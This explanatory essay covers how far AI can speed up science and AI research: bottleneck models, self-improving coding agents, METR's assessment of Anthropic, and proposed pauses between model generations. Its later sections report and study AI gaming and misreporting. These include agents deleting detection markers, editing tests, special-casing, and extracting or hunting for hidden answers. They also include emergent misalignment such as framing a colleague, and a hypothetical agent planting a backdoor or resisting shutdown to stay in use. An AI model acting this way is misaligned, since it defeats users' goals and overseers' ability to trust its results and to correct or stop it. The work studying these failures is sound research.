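| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

For example, AlphaEvolve made an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. That part must therefore have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have cut the total by only about 5%.

The share also depends on how broadly one defines the job. If designing a binder takes three months and testing it takes one, p is 75%, and instant design makes the job four times as fast. In a ten-year drug programme that starts with the binder, the same three months are only 2.5% of the time.

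Better software can also raise the share of programmes that succeed, a benefit Amdahl's law leaves out because it is about how long one programme takes. Suppose one drug programme in ten succeeds. If better predictions raised that to one in five, the same laboratories would produce twice as many drugs, even if every programme still took ten years.

### More code, but few more releases

Software development shows what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who use all three kinds of tool: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that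 work alone.

| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, which they measure by commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The researchers blame the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their model gives the gain at one stage when output from the stage before it rises by a factor A:

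G = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to more input from the previous stage. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code gives about 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far plentiful code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s.

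Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is about 0.25, which makes the ceiling even lower, because extra code hardly helps if nobody has time to review it. With θ at 0.5 and an unlimited supply of code, Amdahl's law would allow a doubling, but their formula allows a gain of only 26%.

Developers in the study chose whether to adopt the tools, so even careful matching may leave some bias. The data mostly exclude private company software, and a count of releases doesn't show whether each release contains more than it used to. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months, even where the number of new apps had jumped. The figures reflect agents whose work people must still review. A superintelligence that reviewed and released its own programs would remove both that bottleneck and the human check on its work.

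### Decades of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that AI could overcome such bottlenecks in biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Besides analysing data, the system would choose experiments, direct the people and robots who carry them out, and invent new methods.

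Amodei accepts that experiments, missing data and human rules would slow progress. He expects these limits to be the main constraint at first, but AI to find more ways around them over time. He argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few broad discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that talented researchers could have made some of them much earlier. Scientists noticed the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If many more such researchers could make these discoveries ten times as fast, a century's worth might arrive in a decade.

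Amodei also thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs don't work very well. This has good statistical support, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. His example is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which regulators approved in about nine months.

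Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much slower change. The reasoning in their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) applies to biology, though the paper isn't specifically about it. The paper distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Progress in the method doesn't automatically speed up the other two. Where mistakes can kill people, organisations adopt new technology slowly because they need evidence that it is safe, which takes time to collect in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, and the two researchers expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

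The two positions are partly compatible, because a discovery can come long before most patients benefit from it. Amodei could be right about how fast laboratories will make discoveries, and Narayanan and Kapoor about how slowly those discoveries will reach patients. They disagree mainly about how far greater intelligence can shorten the steps that happen outside a computer. Fifty years of progress in five is a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, a system that worked 100 times as fast as people would need to speed up 91% of the work to achieve that.

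Demirer and colleagues' results favour the slower view, at least for today's systems, because gains shrank at every stage that depended on people, even in software, where adoption is unusually easy. The vaccines show that trials can go much faster, but governments had paid for production in advance, infections were common enough to give quick results, and researchers had been working on mRNA for decades. Amodei's forecast is conjecture, and the slower one is an extrapolation from technologies that could not redesign experiments themselves.

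### What would make the share grow

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed p, but better software could raise p by turning more of the work into computation. Accurate simulations could replace some laboratory tests instead of only helping to choose which molecules to test. Suppose the ten-year drug programme consists of two years of computation, three years of laboratory and animal work, and five years of trials in people.

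| Change, added to those above | Years left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Computation takes no time | 8 | 1.25 |
| Simulation replaces two years of laboratory work | 6 | 1.7 |
| A reliable blood test shows early whether a drug works, so trials take two years instead of five | 3 | 3.3 |

Replacing the laboratory work with a simulation raises p from 20% to 40%. But researchers must compare the simulation with many real measurements before they can trust it, and for much of biology nobody has made those measurements. A superintelligence could get more out of the existing data than people do, but some questions would still need new experiments.

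Robots could carry out more of those experiments. An agent that controls a laboratory can start each test as soon as the previous one finishes, even overnight. The laboratory would then work as a slow scoring function, and a loop like AlphaEvolve's could extend to problems that Novikov and colleagues had to exclude. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes an early step, in which agents would take over slow analysis, coordination and experimental tasks. Scientists would also have to reorganise their data, because most biological databases are designed for human users. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* calls for data infrastructure that agents can navigate as reliably as humans do.

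The blood test would save more time than either of the other changes, but it depends least on programming. Researchers have to follow patients for years to show that the result predicts who gets better, and regulators then have to accept it. Engineers face similar delays when they have to test a new alloy at high temperature for thousands of hours to see whether it cracks. AI research is at the other extreme, because nearly every experiment is a computation.

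## AI systems that write the code of their successors

If an AI agent improves the code that trains AI models, the next model may be a better programmer and can then improve the training code further. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, did this on a small scale when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This feedback makes AI software a special case. A faster program for simulating molecules helps chemists, but it doesn't make its author a better programmer.

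An agent can work on its successor in several ways. It can make the training code more efficient, so that the same processors produce a more capable model. It can write the practice tasks and scoring functions for reinforcement learning. It can also rewrite the scaffold, the ordinary program that runs around a language model and controls which files the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens when an attempt fails. Rewriting a scaffold takes minutes, while training a leading model takes months, so scaffolds are much easier to experiment with.

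### Gödel machines

Good's argument left open how a machine would determine that its new design was better. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* a program that may change any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the change will help. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code and a utility function, which scores how well it is doing. A component called the proof searcher then works systematically through possible proofs.

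For example, before replacing a slow sorting routine with merge sort, the machine must prove both that merge sort is faster and that switching now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite the machine accepts globally optimal.

The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function were badly chosen, every step could have a valid proof and the machine would still keep getting better at the wrong thing.

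It is also rarely possible to prove that a useful change is useful. An agent that repairs software might do better if it always reran the failing test before editing anything. The result depends on the faults it will meet and on how a language model with billions of parameters reacts to the extra text. Nobody knows how to express either as axioms, so a Gödel machine would reject the change even if it were good. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build such a machine until powerful language-model agents arrived, and some of the systems that followed do not require proofs.

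### The Darwin Gödel Machine

One of them tests its changes instead. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a loop that works as follows.

1. An archive starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold.
2. The system picks one of the agents in the archive as a parent.
3. The parent receives its own code as a programming task and changes it, which produces a child.
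4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks with known answers.
5. If the child still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive and may become a parent later. The system discards the rest.

This resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, except that the program being improved also writes the next improvement. As an agent gets better at repairing other people's code, it should also get better at repairing its own.

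The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source programs, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to review their own solutions. Newer models score far higher on SWE-bench without such changes, so the result matters mainly as a demonstration of the method.

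A system that keeps whatever changes score well on a test will sometimes keep one that was just lucky. If 80 agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, took a test of 200 tasks, the best of them would probably score about 58% or 59%. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is much too large to be explained by luck, but luck might fully explain a later gain of 3 points.

The language model stayed the same throughout, so the agents were learning to make better use of its fixed ability. They also couldn't change the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive.

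*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later systems that relaxed some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants' scores as well as its own. An agent that scores 35% but whose children average 45% is a more promising parent than one that scores 40% but whose children average 38%. Live-SWE-Agent changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while it is working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. None of these systems trains a new frontier model, which is what the large AI companies would need an agent to do.

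### Whether each improvement comes sooner than the last

A system that improves itself may get better at finding further improvements, but those improvements may also get harder to find, so its progress won't necessarily accelerate. A simple model shows which effect is stronger.

Let A be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of hardware. Let E be all the research effort spent so far, and suppose that

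A = E^r

The number r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the software level. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, the company must multiply E by 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies E by the same factor again, from a larger starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. But the effort now arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

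2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort but takes only 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Five doublings (32 times better) | Ten doublings (1,024 times better) |
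|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 9.9 years | 53 years |

When r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only 9.2 years, so the formula predicts infinitely good software at a definite date. Real software would reach some limit first, as sorting algorithms do. The acceleration is also small at first, since the second doubling takes only about six weeks less than the first.

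A sudden jump could come instead from the switch to AI researchers. If a company's research effort rose tenfold when AI took over the work, every duration in the table would fall to a tenth of its length. With r at 1.2, the software would be 1,024 times better within eight months.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses past research to judge whether r is above 1, by comparing growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency. For example, if total effort doubled, r would be 1.2 if software became 2.3 times as efficient, but 0.7 if it became only 1.6 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson thought r was probably somewhat above 1, but with wide uncertainty. Both quantities are hard to measure, and fairly small errors could move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. The past data also come from human researchers, and r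 may fall as the easier ideas run out.

### Research with a fixed number of processors

AI researchers also need processors on which to try out their ideas. Suppose that effort depends on both thinking and computing, so that

effort = A^a × C^(1 − a)

where C is the supply of computing for experiments and a is the importance of thinking, between 0 and 1. If C is fixed, doubling A multiplies effort by only 2^a. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2 and a at 0.5, that is 1.26, so progress slows down instead of speeding up. To keep accelerating, the company would need a to be above 0.83.

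In this formula, better thinking can make up for some missing experiments. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ in Demirer and colleagues' model. If σ is above 1, enough clever researchers could get by with few experiments, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of processors eventually limits effort. Once a company reached that limit, with r at 1.2, each doubling would take 1.78 times as long as the last.

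*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The paper's basic model implied that the two can replace each other, but a second model, which accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, implied that neither is much use without the other.

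The difference comes from how large an experiment has to be. A company with 10,000 processors could try 1,000 ideas a day if each needed 10 processors for a day. If it could only test an idea properly by training a model on all 10,000 for a week, it could try one idea a week. A superintelligence would presumably choose that idea better than a human, and might find ways to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Data from four companies can't show how much that would help.

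### How much AI contributes at the AI companies

AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google reported in April that AI wrote about three quarters of its new code.

Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone must have at least doubled each researcher's total output, assuming that the code is no wordier and each line is as useful as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked his mathematics, but no second human did.

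There are reasons to doubt the conclusion. In Demirer and colleagues' study, developers who used every kind of AI tool produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much faster research becomes. If programming took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI removed 80% of that, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of only about 1.5 times.

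Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of the research work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

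Other companies have made similar claims in less detail. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

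METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the rate to be "around twice" the earlier one, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

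Some of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier Anthropic estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

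When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would clearly count against the estimate of 1.9.

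METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the effects of these causes add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI mostly assists human researchers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

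In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Both figures could still be right, since doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall pace.

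The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR's own tests show much weaker results on tasks that require judgement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of these obstacles several times during the work and isn't confident in its conclusion.

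The public can't check much of this because Anthropic cut material from METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts make the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

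### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by then the company plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

Anthropic and METR have disagreed about how close the company was to the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but, in its view, had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*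 (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

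### Reasons to expect a slower loop

In response to the METR report, thezvi wrote that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for AI-led research and found that Claude would lead most of that research by mid-2027. Other evidence suggests that agents still lack some of the abilities needed for this.

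For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, the agents did the programming but failed at the research, which fits the weaker results METR found on tasks that need judgement.

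Naam made a related argument in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He found that OpenAI's models had hardly improved on the company's real research tasks, even though their benchmark scores were rising. OpenAI's later figures count against this, because success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. His more recent finding, that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time have hardly grown longer, is harder to dismiss, because agents would need to be very reliable to build their successors without people.

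METR's figure of two also shows only that AI is speeding up research now. It doesn't show whether r is above 1, because the capability index doesn't measure software efficiency and people still do much of the work. If r is below 1, progress could slow down even after AI has doubled the pace of research.

### Flaws that pass to the next generation

If AI systems build their successors, a mistake in one generation can affect all the later ones. Suppose an agent writes the tests used to train its successor to repair payment programs, and those tests only send orders one at a time. Programs that pay twice when two servers receive the same order at the same moment would pass every test, so the successor could learn to write them. It may then leave the same case out of the tests it writes for the next generation, and people who compare the new tests with the old ones would find nothing unusual.

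A system could similarly pass on flaws in its aims. If a model rates its successor's answers and scores those that look finished slightly higher than those that admit a doubt, training will strengthen that bias in the successor. The successor may then apply a stronger bias when it rates the next model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a small case of an agent interfering with its own evaluation. The developers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect these claims. A system that selects agents by score could pick an agent like this as the parent of the next generation. The developers caught the problem because the program was short and they had time to read it.

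The time available to test each generation shrinks as progress accelerates. If testing takes three months per generation, and each generation is one doubling in the model with r at 1.2, testing would take up a quarter of the first generation, which would last a year, but almost 80% of the eleventh, which would last 3.8 months. If AI had also raised research effort tenfold, even the first generation would last five weeks, and its successor would be ready before the tests were finished.

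The risk also grows with the number of generations. If each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a lasting flaw that nobody notices, ten generations have a 40% chance of acquiring at least one. At one generation a year, people would have a decade to discover a flaw from the systems' behaviour. In the fastest case above, they would have less than eight months.

AI systems could also speed up testing, and a better successor might notice flaws that its predecessor missed. Such testing would help most with mistakes that any careful programmer would recognise, and less with flaws that the testing system shared with the system it was testing. Some faults take a long time to appear, however good the testers are. Microsoft's gateway bug did no harm for more than three months, until traffic changed.

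In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

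With a 90-day wait after each generation, ten generations would take at least two and a half years, however fast the research became. Companies could respond by making each generation a larger step, but people would then have more changes to examine at once. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep the regulator's aims in line with the public's. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days while its competitors did not could lose its whole lead.

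## How a program can satisfy the request and defeat its purpose

A longer wait between generations of AI models gives people more time for testing, but testing helps only if a system that passes the tests also does what people wanted. Today's coding agents often pass tests in ways nobody wanted. A superintelligence might do the same because the request was wrong, because it had learned to satisfy the measure instead of the request, or because it had aims of its own.

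### Three failures in one payment program

The bank asked for a rule against duplicate payments that also held back legitimate payments from customers who bought two identical coffees within a minute. An agent that programmed the rule exactly as requested would cause the same problem, however skilled it was, unless it thought to ask about such purchases.

Now suppose the request is right, and the bank supplies 40 test orders with the correct answers. The agent writes a program that recognises those 40 orders, returns the expected answer to each and pays every other order without checking it. Programmers call this special-casing. It is a form of reward hacking, because the agent has learned to pass the tests without writing a program that checks orders.

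An agent with an aim of its own might write a working check for duplicates. If training had left it with a tendency to keep itself in use, for example, it might also add a hidden way back into the bank's servers in case the bank replaced it.

The bank can correct a wrong request by rewording it and expose special-casing by trying a 41st order. Neither step would reliably reveal the hidden way in, because the duplicate check works. It can also be hard to tell from an agent's actions which failure has occurred. An agent that deletes a failing test may have judged the test obsolete, may have learned that deleting tests earns rewards, or may be hiding something.

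### How training rewards shortcuts

Developers build many of the tasks they use to train coding models from bugs that somebody already fixed in public projects (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). They reset the code to its state before the fix and give the model a description of the bug. The model earns a reward if its code passes hidden tests.

The model earns the same reward however it passes the tests. It might repair the fault, write code that works only for the tested cases, tamper with the tests, or find and use a copy of the original repair that the developers forgot to remove. Training then makes whichever method it used more likely.

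Training could spread a shortcut quickly when honest work often fails. Suppose honest work solves a hard task 10% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time, but the model tries the shortcut in only 1% of attempts. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each method in proportion to its success, the odds that the model uses the shortcut rise ninefold per round. It would use the shortcut in 8% of attempts after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. On an easy task that honest work solves 95% of the time, the same shortcut would slowly become rarer. Real training is more gradual and often includes penalties for known tricks, but a penalty works only on tricks that the developers can detect.

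### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Shortcuts are hard to count with ordinary tests, because a program that passes may have done what was asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written request. For example, the request might be for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Any program that passes has therefore violated the request. For the larger tasks, the researchers also checked that the original correct solution failed the altered tests.

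ImpossibleBench measures how often coding agents pass tests that a correct program would fail. The agents were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the request. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of 349 tasks from real projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short self-contained puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test or gave different answers to the same question on successive calls.

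The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction but only 1% under the strictest one. If the loose instruction told the agent to pass all the tests, one could blame the request. But the request doesn't explain GPT-5's 54% cheating rate, because those agents had strict instructions. Letting agents hand an impossible task back to a human cut that rate to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

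### An 11-hour model or a 270-hour one

Cheating can also make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

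| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Counting a shortcut as a failure may underrate the model, which might otherwise have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that used shortcuts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but judged from other test results that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

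OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Gui tested whether models look for leaked answers even when there are none to find. He chose 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and gave eight models three attempts at each. He cut off internet access and removed the later history of each project, which would have contained the fix. A ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline.

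Nearly every model searched for the existing fix. Models usually began searching after an honest attempt had stalled, and in the worst cases they went beyond the project's history and searched the rest of the machine. They tended to search more often on harder tasks, as the calculation above would predict. One model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested on a benchmark, and kept searching. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating.

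Zhong and colleagues found that difficulty had the opposite effect, with models cheating more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. When a task has an honest solution, as Gui's tasks do, a capable model has less need of a shortcut if the task is easy. The impossible tasks can only be passed by cheating, and a shortcut is probably easier to find in a program that the model understands.

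Gui thinks the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but he did not train any models to check it. A stuck engineer might also look for an existing fix, so some of the behavior Gui counts would be sensible in an ordinary job. Searching a bank's computers for things the bank never offered would be more serious.

### From shortcuts to wider misbehaviour

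A model that learns to take shortcuts in coding might also behave badly in other tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic's researchers told models about certain shortcuts, either in the instructions or through extra training documents, then trained them on real coding tasks from the company's own training, where those shortcuts worked. Models that learned to use the shortcuts also behaved badly on tests unrelated to coding.

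One possible explanation is that when a model passes a test by breaking a rule, training strengthens both that particular trick and a general readiness to break rules. The shortcut would then have helped give the model something closer to an aim of its own.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on four open models. When the instructions described the shortcuts but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. When the models knew about the shortcuts only from documents, two of the four learned to use them.

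The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The models that had learned from documents had overall misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test in which a model could frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. For some models, the documents alone raised the score before any coding practice, and one comparison model drifted towards misbehaviour even though its training offered no working shortcuts. The experiment therefore supports Anthropic's finding that such spillover can happen, but doesn't show that it usually does.

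### Bostrom's argument about tools

If the danger comes from an AI's aims, people could try to build an AI without any. Some people have proposed tool AI, which the EA Forum describes as resembling a tool rather than an agent, as a way around the alignment problem. The user would state a criterion, the tool would search for a program that met it, and nothing would run until the user chose to run it.

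Bostrom argued in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* that it might not be safe to have a superintelligent tool search for a program that meets a user's criterion. In ordinary programming, a person works out the steps and so has some idea of what the program will do. A user of such a tool would supply only the criterion. Many different programs may satisfy it, including some that the user would never have wanted, and a powerful search can find programs that no person would have thought of. The tool could therefore produce an unwanted program even if it had no goals of its own.

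An enormous number of such programs can pass the same tests. Suppose a program answers yes or no to orders written in 16 bits, so there are 65,536 possible orders. A thousand tests fix the answers to a thousand of them. Each of the other 64,536 answers can be yes or no, so 2^64,536 different behaviours pass every test, and the bank wants only one of them.

Zhong and colleagues recount a 1998 example in which an evolutionary algorithm searched for a way to land simulated aircraft. It found a force too large for the simulator to store as a number, so the simulator recorded it as zero and the landing got a perfect score. Nobody would say that the algorithm had aims or meant to deceive anyone.

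Bostrom also worried that the search itself could lead the tool to behave like an agent. A sufficiently sophisticated search would need to plan how to proceed, and a plan for finding a better program might include getting more computing power.

The risk depends largely on what the search can return. A route planner may pick a bad road, but its answer will always be a route. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing machines in Google's data centres was one short formula, which engineers could read before they used it. A search through all possible programs has no such limit, because a program can do whatever the computer allows. Favouring short programs would avoid most of the strange ones, since a table of memorised answers is usually longer than a rule that works. But a program that pays everything is shorter than one that checks for duplicates, so the search could still return a program that defeats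 the purpose. If the tool has to wait for permission, someone can inspect the program before it runs. The bank loses that protection if it decides inspection is too slow and lets the tool run its own programs.

### Omohundro's argument about resources and shutdown

Even an agent with a harmless aim could have reasons to do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve and protect themselves and to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and thought they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

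An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. Suppose its only aim is to finish translating the bank's old programs into Rust, and it would succeed 90% of the time if left running. A 10% chance that someone will switch it off first lowers its chance of success to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Preventing the shutdown would restore the 90%, and getting more processors might raise it further. The same calculation applies whether the aim is to cure a disease or rob a bank.

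Resisting shutdown is also risky. If people would notice the attempt 20% of the time and shut the agent down for good, its chance of finishing would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so it would do better to leave the off switch alone. If they would notice only 1% of the time, its chance would be 89%, and it would do better to resist. A weak system and a superintelligence with exactly the same aim could therefore behave differently, and the weak system's good behaviour would be little evidence that the superintelligence would behave well.

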